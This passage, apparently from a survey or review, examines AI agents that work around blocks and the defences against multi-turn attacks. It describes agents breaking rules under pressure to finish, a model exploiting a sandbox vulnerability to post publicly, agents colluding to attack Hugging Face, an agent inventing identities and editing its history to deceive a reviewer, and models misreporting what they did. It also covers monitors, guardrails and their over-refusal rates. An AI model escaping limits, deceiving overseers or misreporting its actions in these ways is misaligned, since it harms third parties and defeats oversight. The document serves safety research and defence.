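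Agents can make false claims after a block in other settings too. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, the agent Search-R1 almost never declined to answer. It searched more often when the search tool refused, and in 72 percent of the resulting wrong answers, it cited a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent reported that it had obtained permission to stop a group of servers, but the approval came only after it had stopped them. In another case from that paper, Muse Glimmer worked around a denied edit to a locked file and disclosed both the denial and the workaround in its report. Disclosing a workaround gives the user a chance to undo it but doesn't make it legitimate.

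### Whether persistence is a fault

Agents that get around a block are often described as too persistent. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this description on 12 open models in simulated workplaces. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent gets a task it can't complete without breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures before a payment. The approvers are away and the agent has no way to ask anyone, so it can follow the rule only by leaving the task unfinished.

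In the persistent condition, the agent was instructed to finish the task, and the surrounding program sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Violations rose from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user had stated it directly. Lee and colleagues cite a recent incident in which agents trained to be persistent turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

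The agents had rarely missed the rule they broke. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used one of the workplace tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning.

The persistent agent was told not to leave the task unfinished, which contradicted a rule that made finishing impossible. The experiment therefore measures what happens when an operator demands completion, and a persistent agent without that instruction might behave differently. The demand to finish seems to matter more than the extra turns the agent gets when the program sends it back to work. Half of the cases in which only the persistent agent broke the rule occurred before the program had first sent it back. In a separate test, the program sent the agent back with only an automated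 notice and no instruction to continue, and this made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons.

Persistence also has a smaller effect on violations than the location of the rule or the choice of model. Without persistence, the violation rate was 27.5 percentage points higher when the rule was in a document than when the user stated it. Six of the models broke document rules in at least half of the tasks even without persistence, and the other six in at most 6.2 percent. With persistence, the rate was 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b but only 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3, so strong pressure to finish a task does not always lead an agent to break a rule.

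The same trait is useful when a permitted route exists. Davidovich and colleagues showed that 82 of their 89 tasks remained solvable under the strictest restrictions. On those tasks, the restrictions lowered the agents' success rate only from 72.5 to 65.1 percent, and the agents gave up early only slightly more often. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84 percent of restricted runs, about as often as without restrictions, but at nearly three times the median cost. An agent that stopped at the first denial would have failed many tasks it was allowed to complete.

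Repeating a call also helps, but mostly when the fault is temporary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a program that repeats certain failed queries by coding agents at most twice, after one and two seconds. The retries overcame every temporary fault that triggered them and none of the 101 lasting ones. Two retries were therefore enough for the temporary faults, though they did not significantly improve the agents' success on whole tasks.

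*Unfinished-Bench* can't show whether the benefits of persistence outweigh its risks, because the researchers ran the tasks that had no rule only in the non-persistent condition. Running those tasks with persistence too would show how much more legitimate work it produces. Giving agents a way to reach an absent approver would show how many violations happen because agents have no one to ask.

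## Reports from systems in use

Researchers devised the situations in nearly all the experiments described so far, from the refund queue to the blocked downloads. Developers and public institutes also publish accounts of what AI systems did to real users and organizations. Most have no control condition and few numbers, but they can show that a behaviour occurs outside tests.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

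OpenAI, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

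OpenAI had planned to publish more on the subject after its next major update, but brought the post forward because of what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It named none of them. In the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, Edwards (2025) notes that the post followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after extensive interactions with ChatGPT.

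A person in crisis is usually not trying to defeat a safeguard, so the statement extends the problem beyond deliberate jailbreaks. But OpenAI gave no figures for how long the conversations were or how often the safeguards failed. Its example could also occur without the safeguards weakening, because a small constant risk per reply adds up over hundreds of replies, as in *TRACE*. The post gives no evidence that the risk per reply rises, though OpenAI may have had some.

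A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a first figure, estimating that the latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of long conversations. These were based on real situations and chosen because the models were likely to fail in them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the figure counts safe replies or safe conversations, which affects what it means for one user. Clinicians also disagree at times about what counts as a good reply. Those who rated ChatGPT's responses to mental health conversations agreed with each other in 71 to 77 percent of cases.

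A request late in a long conversation may look harmless by itself and be worrying only in light of something the user wrote much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in such conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

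The same update added safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. Training on single conversations can't supply this information, because a new chat starts with an empty history. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether people or automated graders rated them. An error in a note could make the model refuse a harmless request, but OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats.

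The two weaknesses need nearly opposite remedies. The model should keep to its first response despite later messages in the August 2025 example, but it has to let earlier messages change its response in the May 2026 cases. Making the model pay less attention to the conversation history might help with the August 2025 weakness but would worsen the other.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the fullest account of an agent that continued past a limit during ordinary work. The agent ran on an internal general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group at OpenAI used it under monitoring. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit of their sandbox, but this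 model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a vulnerability and submitted the result publicly.

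OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later records in the contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the submission.

The conflicting instructions may explain why the model started on the public submission, but they hardly explain why it persisted. The word "only" largely ruled out a second channel, and the sandbox enforced the same restriction. After the block, a model unsure which instruction applied had a good reason to ask.

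According to OpenAI, the earlier models were less persistent, did not find vulnerabilities and gave up on the public submission. This suggests that at least some of them had also tried to follow the contest's instructions and failed. If so, the new model was no worse at choosing between instructions, and the earlier ones had been safe partly because they gave up. An evaluation that recorded only whether a result became public would not have shown this.

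In the second case OpenAI describes, the agent worked around a check that had blocked it and said so.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing evaluations had not captured these failures, so it built new ones from the incidents, and it reports that better results on them accompanied safer behaviour in use. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures for either claim. The training is consistent with the results from SCARBench, where repeating a forgotten rule made most agents safer. But better memory might not have prevented the public post, because in that case the model had two instructions and acted on the wrong one. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and gave users better ways to inspect long runs.

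Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. The replays couldn't match the original situations exactly, because the model's output is partly random and OpenAI could only roughly reconstruct the environments. OpenAI also chose the cases and judged the severity itself. Because the set was small and built from known failures, the test is reasonable evidence that the safeguards catch similar failures but weak evidence about new ones.

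The "low severity" rating also deserves some caution. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did no damage, but the timeout doesn't make the attempt less serious.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomes the pause but objects to monitoring as a long-term solution. He argues that incidents can help a developer find an underlying problem, but that patching each failure lets that problem grow. OpenAI's account supports part of this objection, since it attributes the failures to persistence, which also makes the model useful.

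### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI's investigators found evidence linking other OpenAI agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack came from internal tests of hacking ability, not from staff use of a model, but it reached real systems outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible.

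In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program, and the instructions made clear that only that weakness counted. The agents were meant to have no contact with each other or the internet. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was out of scope but joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

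Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. In a technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The situation resembles the one in *Unfinished-Bench*, except that nobody intended these tasks to be impossible.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to come across the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more willing to break rules as they work. It would help separate these explanations to measure, on the same tasks, how likely agents that haven't yet taken part are to do so at each stage.

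Training probably contributed as well. In a review of its own past runs, OpenAI found that agents had sometimes received a reward after getting around an obstacle by means outside the task. This behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Such rewards could plausibly teach a model to persist without regard for limits, because a reward for finishing the task also reinforces whatever the agent did to finish it. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

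OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. Its own timeline suggests that some of these conditions were less unusual. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to get around a restriction after receiving a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. Within a week, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes.

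After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding program of OpenAI's coding product. This is the closest the report comes to a controlled experiment, although the instructions and the program were changed together. The result suggests that the evaluation conditions mattered a great deal, and that the incident is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same.

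### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI gives enough detail to work out the figures by model:

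| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the reviewer whose approval it needed. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was blocked by a human decision rather than an error message, and it responded with false claims and a forbidden method.

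The runs are weaker evidence that agents ignore explicit rules. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped a sandbox. It also hadn't told them not to deceive people or act against outside systems, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also can't tell when the agents understood that they were acting on real people.

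The table records what happened in these runs and does not rank the models. The figures were 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but they weren't. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belong to a single sustained effort. The errors in the prompts may also have affected the two models unequally.

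### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of similar behaviour. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests showed that the model went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

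Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles. The laboratory tests of blocks showed the same trade-off, which here became a reason to withhold a product. This doesn't establish that the gain in persistence caused the loss in obedience, and OpenAI still has to investigate the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

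In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident isn't evidence about that model, although news reports often mention the two together.

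Some of the missing figures are available for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested in simulation without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. In some tests GPT-6 Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it. Unstated limits therefore can't explain all of this behaviour, though they might explain the behaviour in AISI's July runs. AISI acknowledges that awareness of the simulation may have made the model less careful.

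### What the reports can establish and who chose their contents

An incident report can show that a behaviour occurs outside a test designed to produce it. The evidence is especially strong in the Hugging Face case because the records of two companies match, so confirming that the attack took place does not depend on OpenAI's word alone. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among its agents' files.

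If a shop reports that its refund agent exceeded the limit three times last month, customers can't work out a failure rate unless they also know how often the agent encountered the limit and how many of its payments the shop checked. OpenAI gives no such totals for long chats or for its long-running model. Even the detailed count from the Hugging Face incident gives different rates depending on which agents are included. About 700 agents joined the attack, which is more than half of those on the message board but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents also read each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and for some purposes the incident should be counted as a single case.

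The number of known incidents also depends on what developers detect and publish. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity that staff traced to agents in ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later. A developer that monitors closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, so the number of reports can't be used to compare developers.

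It is hard to establish why agents behave as they do, even with full transcripts. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Both explanations may be true of different agents, but they suggest different remedies.

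OpenAI also influenced what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the review and limited the dates. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, agreed with it on seven questions and accepted its right to remove non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their review did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI itself or how the behaviour arose in training. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text. Because the transcripts were long, they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often could not check its work.

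A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticizes OpenAI for setting such terms and taking credit for an independent review, and wants access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for a full investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

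Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July. AISI reported on its own tests, including its mistakes, and plans an outside review by METR. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has the reasons OpenAI gave to the press, but the news reports include no scores from the tests the model failed.

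## Tests of defences that look at the whole conversation

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. Many safeguards still check one message at a time, and even a very accurate filter of this kind can miss harm spread over several messages. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $90 back on a coat, gets it, and later sends the same request again. An honest customer might send that same message once. A filter that checks only the current message can't tell the two customers apart, so it either turns away the honest one or lets the shop pay the other $180.

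A filter that scores only the current message computes f(p_t) and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. If an attack consists entirely of messages that honest users also send, this filter can't catch more of them without blocking more honest users. A filter that also uses the conversation history, computing f(H_(t−1), p_t), can do better because attackers' histories differ from honest users' histories. It can also make new mistakes, since a long harmless conversation contains more that might look suspicious.

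Talokar and colleagues tried a single-message filter against STING, their multi-turn attack on agents. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks and planted instructions, checked each user message to Qwen3-Next and stopped the agent if it flagged one. The agent's harm score fell by 3.8 percent in English and by an average of 0.7 percent in six other languages. The filter flagged only two harmless English prompts.

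*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safeguard. Without a safeguard, ActorAttack succeeded on 77.3 percent of harmful requests to Qwen2 7B. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which classify inputs or outputs, lowered this to 69.9 and 63.5 percent. THRD, which also uses the conversation history, lowered it to 48.7 percent. The systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the history. Running the same filter with and without the earlier turns would isolate it.

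### Lessons in the agent's own input

A developer can try to make the agent itself better at recognizing harm. Li and colleagues, who built MT-AgentRisk, propose ToolShield, in which an agent explores a new tool before using it for real work. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a tool that issues store credit:

1. The agent reads the tool's documentation and considers how each function could do harm, alone or together with its other tools. It writes test tasks for these cases, some with one message and some with several.
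2. It carries out the test tasks in a sandbox, which records its tool calls and whether it refused.
3. It summarizes each run and turns the summary into a written lesson, for example that store credit and refunds for the same order count toward one limit.
4. It adds the lesson to a list, uses it to improve an existing lesson, or drops it if the list already covers the point.

The finished list becomes part of the agent's input whenever it works, and the model needs no further training.

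ToolShield lowered the success rate of the multi-turn attacks in MT-AgentRisk by an average of 30 percentage points across six models. The rate fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72 to 22 percent. It fell by 38 points for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 and by 24 points for Qwen3-Coder. Calculated from the overall average, the mean drop for the other three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, was about 23 points. The smallest drop for any model was 18.6 points.

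On a sample of 100 tasks, ToolShield lowered the attack success rate from 88 to 15 percent for Claude and from 81 to 57 percent for Gemini. LlamaFirewall, which checks both prompts and actions, lowered the rate by only 3 points. Lessons that the agents wrote from the documentation alone, without the sandbox, helped more than LlamaFirewall but less than the full ToolShield method.

Which model applies the lessons seems to matter more than which model writes them. Claude's rate fell by 63 to 73 points whichever model had written its lessons, while Claude's own lessons produced an average drop of 41 points across the models that used them. The lessons also protected Claude in ten-turn conversations, lowering its rate from 58.6 to 11.5 percent. In much longer runs, compaction might remove the lessons, since they are only text in the input, unless the surrounding program puts them back, as in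 constraint pinning.

ToolShield seems to interfere little with ordinary work. Claude completed 95.3 percent of 170 harmless tasks without it and 94.1 percent with it, a difference of two tasks, and refused none either way. With no refusals in 170 tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.7 percent. These were general tasks, and over-refusal is more likely when a harmless request resembles something the lessons warn about. Li and colleagues had a language model write such borderline tasks for the lessons that seemed too strict, and they found no wrongful refusals there either. These results cover only Claude, and the other models may apply the lessons less precisely.

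Talokar and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea, a fixed safety prompt for Qwen3-Next. With up to five attack plans, the harm score fell by an average of 37.3 percent across seven languages. The score on harmless tasks fell by 5.8 percent. Those tasks came in single messages, so the effect on harmless tasks in longer conversations is unknown. A reminder can also disrupt legitimate work already under way, the collateral loss that Wang and colleagues measured.

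In English, the safety prompt reduced the harm score by 38.9 percent to about 41, which is still above the 35.1 for a single prompt to the undefended agent. The safety prompt therefore did not fully cancel out what the attacker gained from using several turns and plans.

### Passing or blocking at each turn

A separate model can also monitor the conversation and decide when to stop it. Shen, Wei and colleagues introduced such a system, TurnGate, in *One Turn Too Late* (2026). At each turn, it reads the conversation so far and either lets it continue or blocks it. It is designed to block at the first turn that would enable harm, because a later block is too late to prevent the harm and an earlier one stops a conversation that is not yet dangerous.

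TurnGate learns from a reward for each decision. In the original method, the training signal for the decision at turn i also includes the rewards for all later decisions:

A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

Here r_j is the reward at turn j and T is the last turn. Wei and colleagues tested whether the later rewards are necessary. They trained versions of TurnGate based on Qwen3 4B in which the signal included at most K later rewards:

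A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+K)

With K = 0, only the current reward counts. Versions that counted more later rewards did better at TurnGate's original blocking threshold. But the versions scored risk on different scales, and most of the difference disappeared once each had its own threshold, chosen on separate validation data.

| Rewards used in training | Threshold | Benign conversations blocked (%) | Harmful, blocked at the right turn (%) | Harmful, blocked too early (%) | Harmful, blocked too late or never (%) |
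|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and all later | Original | 18.2 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Current and all later | Chosen for this version | 22.0 | 40.1 | 37.6 | 22.3 |
| Current only | Chosen for this version | 23.5 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 21.9 |

An overall score, which combines results on benign and harmful conversations and gives partial credit for early blocks, was 0.664 with all later rewards and 0.661 with the current reward alone. Wei and colleagues also measured AUC, which reflects how well each version ranks harmful turns above harmless ones and doesn't depend on a threshold. It was 0.809 with all later rewards and 0.810 with the current reward alone.

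TurnGate may still need the history as input. Every version in the experiment read the full conversation before each decision, and only the training signal changed. Suppose the customer asks for the second $90 at turn 4. During training, a reward at turn 4 can mark blocking as correct without any information from turns 5 or 6. But to make that decision, TurnGate needs input showing that the shop paid $90 at turn 2. Testing whether the history matters as input would require removing the earlier turns from what TurnGate reads.

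The result may also depend on the training data. Wei and colleagues used stored conversations, in which a decision to pass does not affect what the user writes next, so later rewards contain little information about whether an earlier decision was right. With live users, a decision could change the rest of the conversation, and those rewards might become more useful.

Over-refusal is much higher than for ToolShield. All the versions with a newly chosen threshold blocked more than one in five benign conversations. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations were harmful, the version trained on all later rewards would block about 8 of the 10 in time, along with about 218 benign ones. The benign conversations in the dataset may be harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the false-alarm rate in use could be lower. Still, a product that ended this many legitimate conversations would be hard to sell.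 False alarms would be less disruptive if the system asked the user a question or sent the conversation to a slower check instead of blocking it.

### Forecasting a failure

Lin and colleagues try to give a warning before the harmful turn arrives. Their system, RECAST, compares the latest exchange with both recent turns and older parts of the conversation. It then estimates the probability that the first unsafe turn will come one, two or three turns later. The risk score is the sum of these probabilities:

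R_t = π_t(1) + π_t(2) + π_t(3)

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.6, which is above a warning threshold of 0.5.

The researchers trained RECAST on 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. They wrote some of the benign ones by changing risky turns into discussions of safety, so that RECAST would not simply learn to flag sensitive subjects. It forecast 88.3 percent of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and gave false alarms in 12.3 percent of benign conversations. Raising the warning threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6 to 9.8 percent. The higher threshold also lowered the share of failures forecast from 91.8 to 85.7 percent and the average lead time from 3.32 to 2.07 turns.

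RECAST's false alarm rate varied with topic and conversation length. It was 2.4 percent for conversations about misinformation and hate but 24.6 percent for those about privacy. It was 5.3 percent in conversations of up to three turns and 19.3 percent in those of eight or more. The increase with length could occur even if RECAST stayed equally accurate throughout, because a constant 1.8 percent chance of a false alarm at each turn would give 5.3 percent over three turns and 19.6 percent over twelve. Either way, people who have long legitimate conversations would see the most interruptions.

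As a live defence, RECAST lowered the average success rate of four attacks on three older models from 71.5 to 45.9 percent. The forecasting result suggests a much larger effect, because stopping 88.3 percent of the successful attacks would have lowered the rate to about 8 percent. RECAST may forecast less well on new attacks, or some attacks may succeed after a warning. THRD, which uses the history without predicting future turns, lowered the rate to 45.7 percent, so forecasting offered no clear advantage over it. Adding Qwen3Guard to RECAST lowered the rate further, to 40.4 percent. Forecasting adds only about 48 milliseconds per turn.

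### Checking actions against fixed rules

The tool-call guardrail in *LEANGUARD* uses rules that developers write in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The guardrail takes its facts from the operator's database and a log of earlier actions, so a customer's claim that a manager has agreed does not count as approval. Rules can depend on earlier actions, for example by requiring an agent to look up an order before changing it, or by allowing it to change the order only once.

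The guardrail allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and none of these checks fails because of missing data. The developers proved that its decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. If the guardrail has accurate facts and checks every call, the agent can't make a call that the rules forbid, whatever the user has written. A rule that caps the total refund per order would therefore stop the second $90 payment. People still have to check that the rules express what the shop intended, because the proof doesn't cover that.

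The researchers tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Without the guardrail, a language model judge flagged violations of the written policy in 9.7 percent of episodes. That figure is uncertain because the judge was one of the tested models and sometimes ignored relevant evidence. An exact check against the formal rules found at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 episodes, about 2 percent of all episodes. The formal rules cover only part of the written policy, so the true violation rate may lie between the two figures.

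With the guardrail, no forbidden call went through. The judge still flagged 5.6 percent of episodes when the guardrail gave no reason for a denial and 6.5 percent when it explained the denial. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent without explanations and to 70.9 percent with them. Only the drop without explanations was statistically significant. Some of the blocked calls were probably legitimate, since 164 of 1,702 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

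The guardrail interfered much more with harmless tasks on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that includes instructions hidden in tool results. It lowered the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent and of indirect ones from 22.3 to 3.8 percent, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent because the agents had permission to read data but not to change anything. On the phone company's tasks, which seldom require changes, success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent while the success of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. The loss elsewhere therefore comes mostly from the permissions the researchers chose. More generous permissions would restore legitimate work but might let more attacks through, and the experiment doesn't measure that trade-off. The guardrail covers only actions, so it doesn't protect against harm in the text of a reply.

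One way to reduce this drawback is to correct denied calls. For 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, the researchers' program found a similar call that the rules allow, usually one that sends a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran it on recorded denials after the test, so it is unclear how much it would help agents while they work.

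### Information from a tool and permission from the user

Writing permissions for every tool takes work, and some guardrails instead try to infer from the agent's input whether an attacker is behind an action. They estimate how much each part of the input influenced the action and flag it if outside text had more influence than the user's request. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show in *Influence Is Not Authority* why this causes false alarms. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, but long multi-turn tasks also depend heavily on tool results.

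In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user doesn't give Alice's account number, the agent has to look it up. The tool result then has a strong influence on the transfer, although the user chose the recipient. The influence score is roughly

score = support from the user's request − support from outside text

where the support from a source is how much less likely the action becomes when the researchers remove that source. A low score suggests an attack.

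Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the action and the user's permission stayed the same, but a necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. Moving the value to the tool shifted the score towards suspicion in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. Replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a transfer to someone else, shifted the score by an average of only 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma.

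A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed 75 percent of unauthorized actions with Llama's scores and 62.5 percent with Gemma's. A threshold of zero caught 75 percent of unauthorized actions with Llama's scores and 91.7 percent with Gemma's, but it also flagged 62.5 and 72.9 percent of authorized actions, respectively. The score helps distinguish attacks from authorized actions, but no threshold separates them cleanly. These figures come from a small set of constructed cases, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is in practice. The researchers also rebuilt the score from a published description because the code was not available.

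A more elaborate monitor, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to reason about the influential text. It lowered attack success from 16 to 0 percent on 200 test inputs, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 60 to 28 percent.

A false alarm can do harm even if the agent is allowed to continue afterwards. In live runs with a third guardrail, AttriGuard, the outside text conflicted with the user's request. The agent still did what the user wanted after 12 of 13 blocks of unauthorized actions, but after none of nine blocks of authorized actions. These small samples suggest that an agent may treat a wrongful block as a reason to abandon the correct action.

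### Attackers who respond to the defence

Most of these tests use attacks prepared without the defence in mind. A real attacker can try something else after a refusal, and a determined one may study the defence and design an attack against it. None of the main experiments included an attacker who had done this.

| Defence | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|
| ToolShield | Conversations written in advance |
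| Prompt Guard and the safety prompt | An attacker that reads each reply and retries, with up to five plans |
| TurnGate, as retrained by Wei and colleagues | Stored conversations |
| RECAST | Four published attacks, two of them absent from its training data |
| Lean guardrail | Attacks from an existing benchmark |
| Influence score | Unauthorized actions chosen by the researchers |

Prepared conversations probably make a defence look stronger than it is. ToolShield, for example, lowered the attack success rate against Claude from 93 to 18 percent on conversations by experienced red teamers. This shows that the lessons the agent drew from attacks it had invented also work on different kinds of attack. But in a live test, the red teamers could have revised their messages after the new refusals.

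The STING trials come closer to real use, because the attacker receives feedback after each refusal by the defended agent. X-Teaming, one of the attacks on RECAST, also responds to the model's replies. Adaptation by the attacker may partly explain why the reductions in these two studies are smaller than in the ToolShield tests, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Talokar and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

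The guarantee in *LEANGUARD* depends less on the choice of attacks. A more persuasive attacker may convince the model to attempt a forbidden payment, but the guardrail will still deny it if the rules and data are correct. This is a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. The guarantee does not cover how the system records a customer's consent. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.
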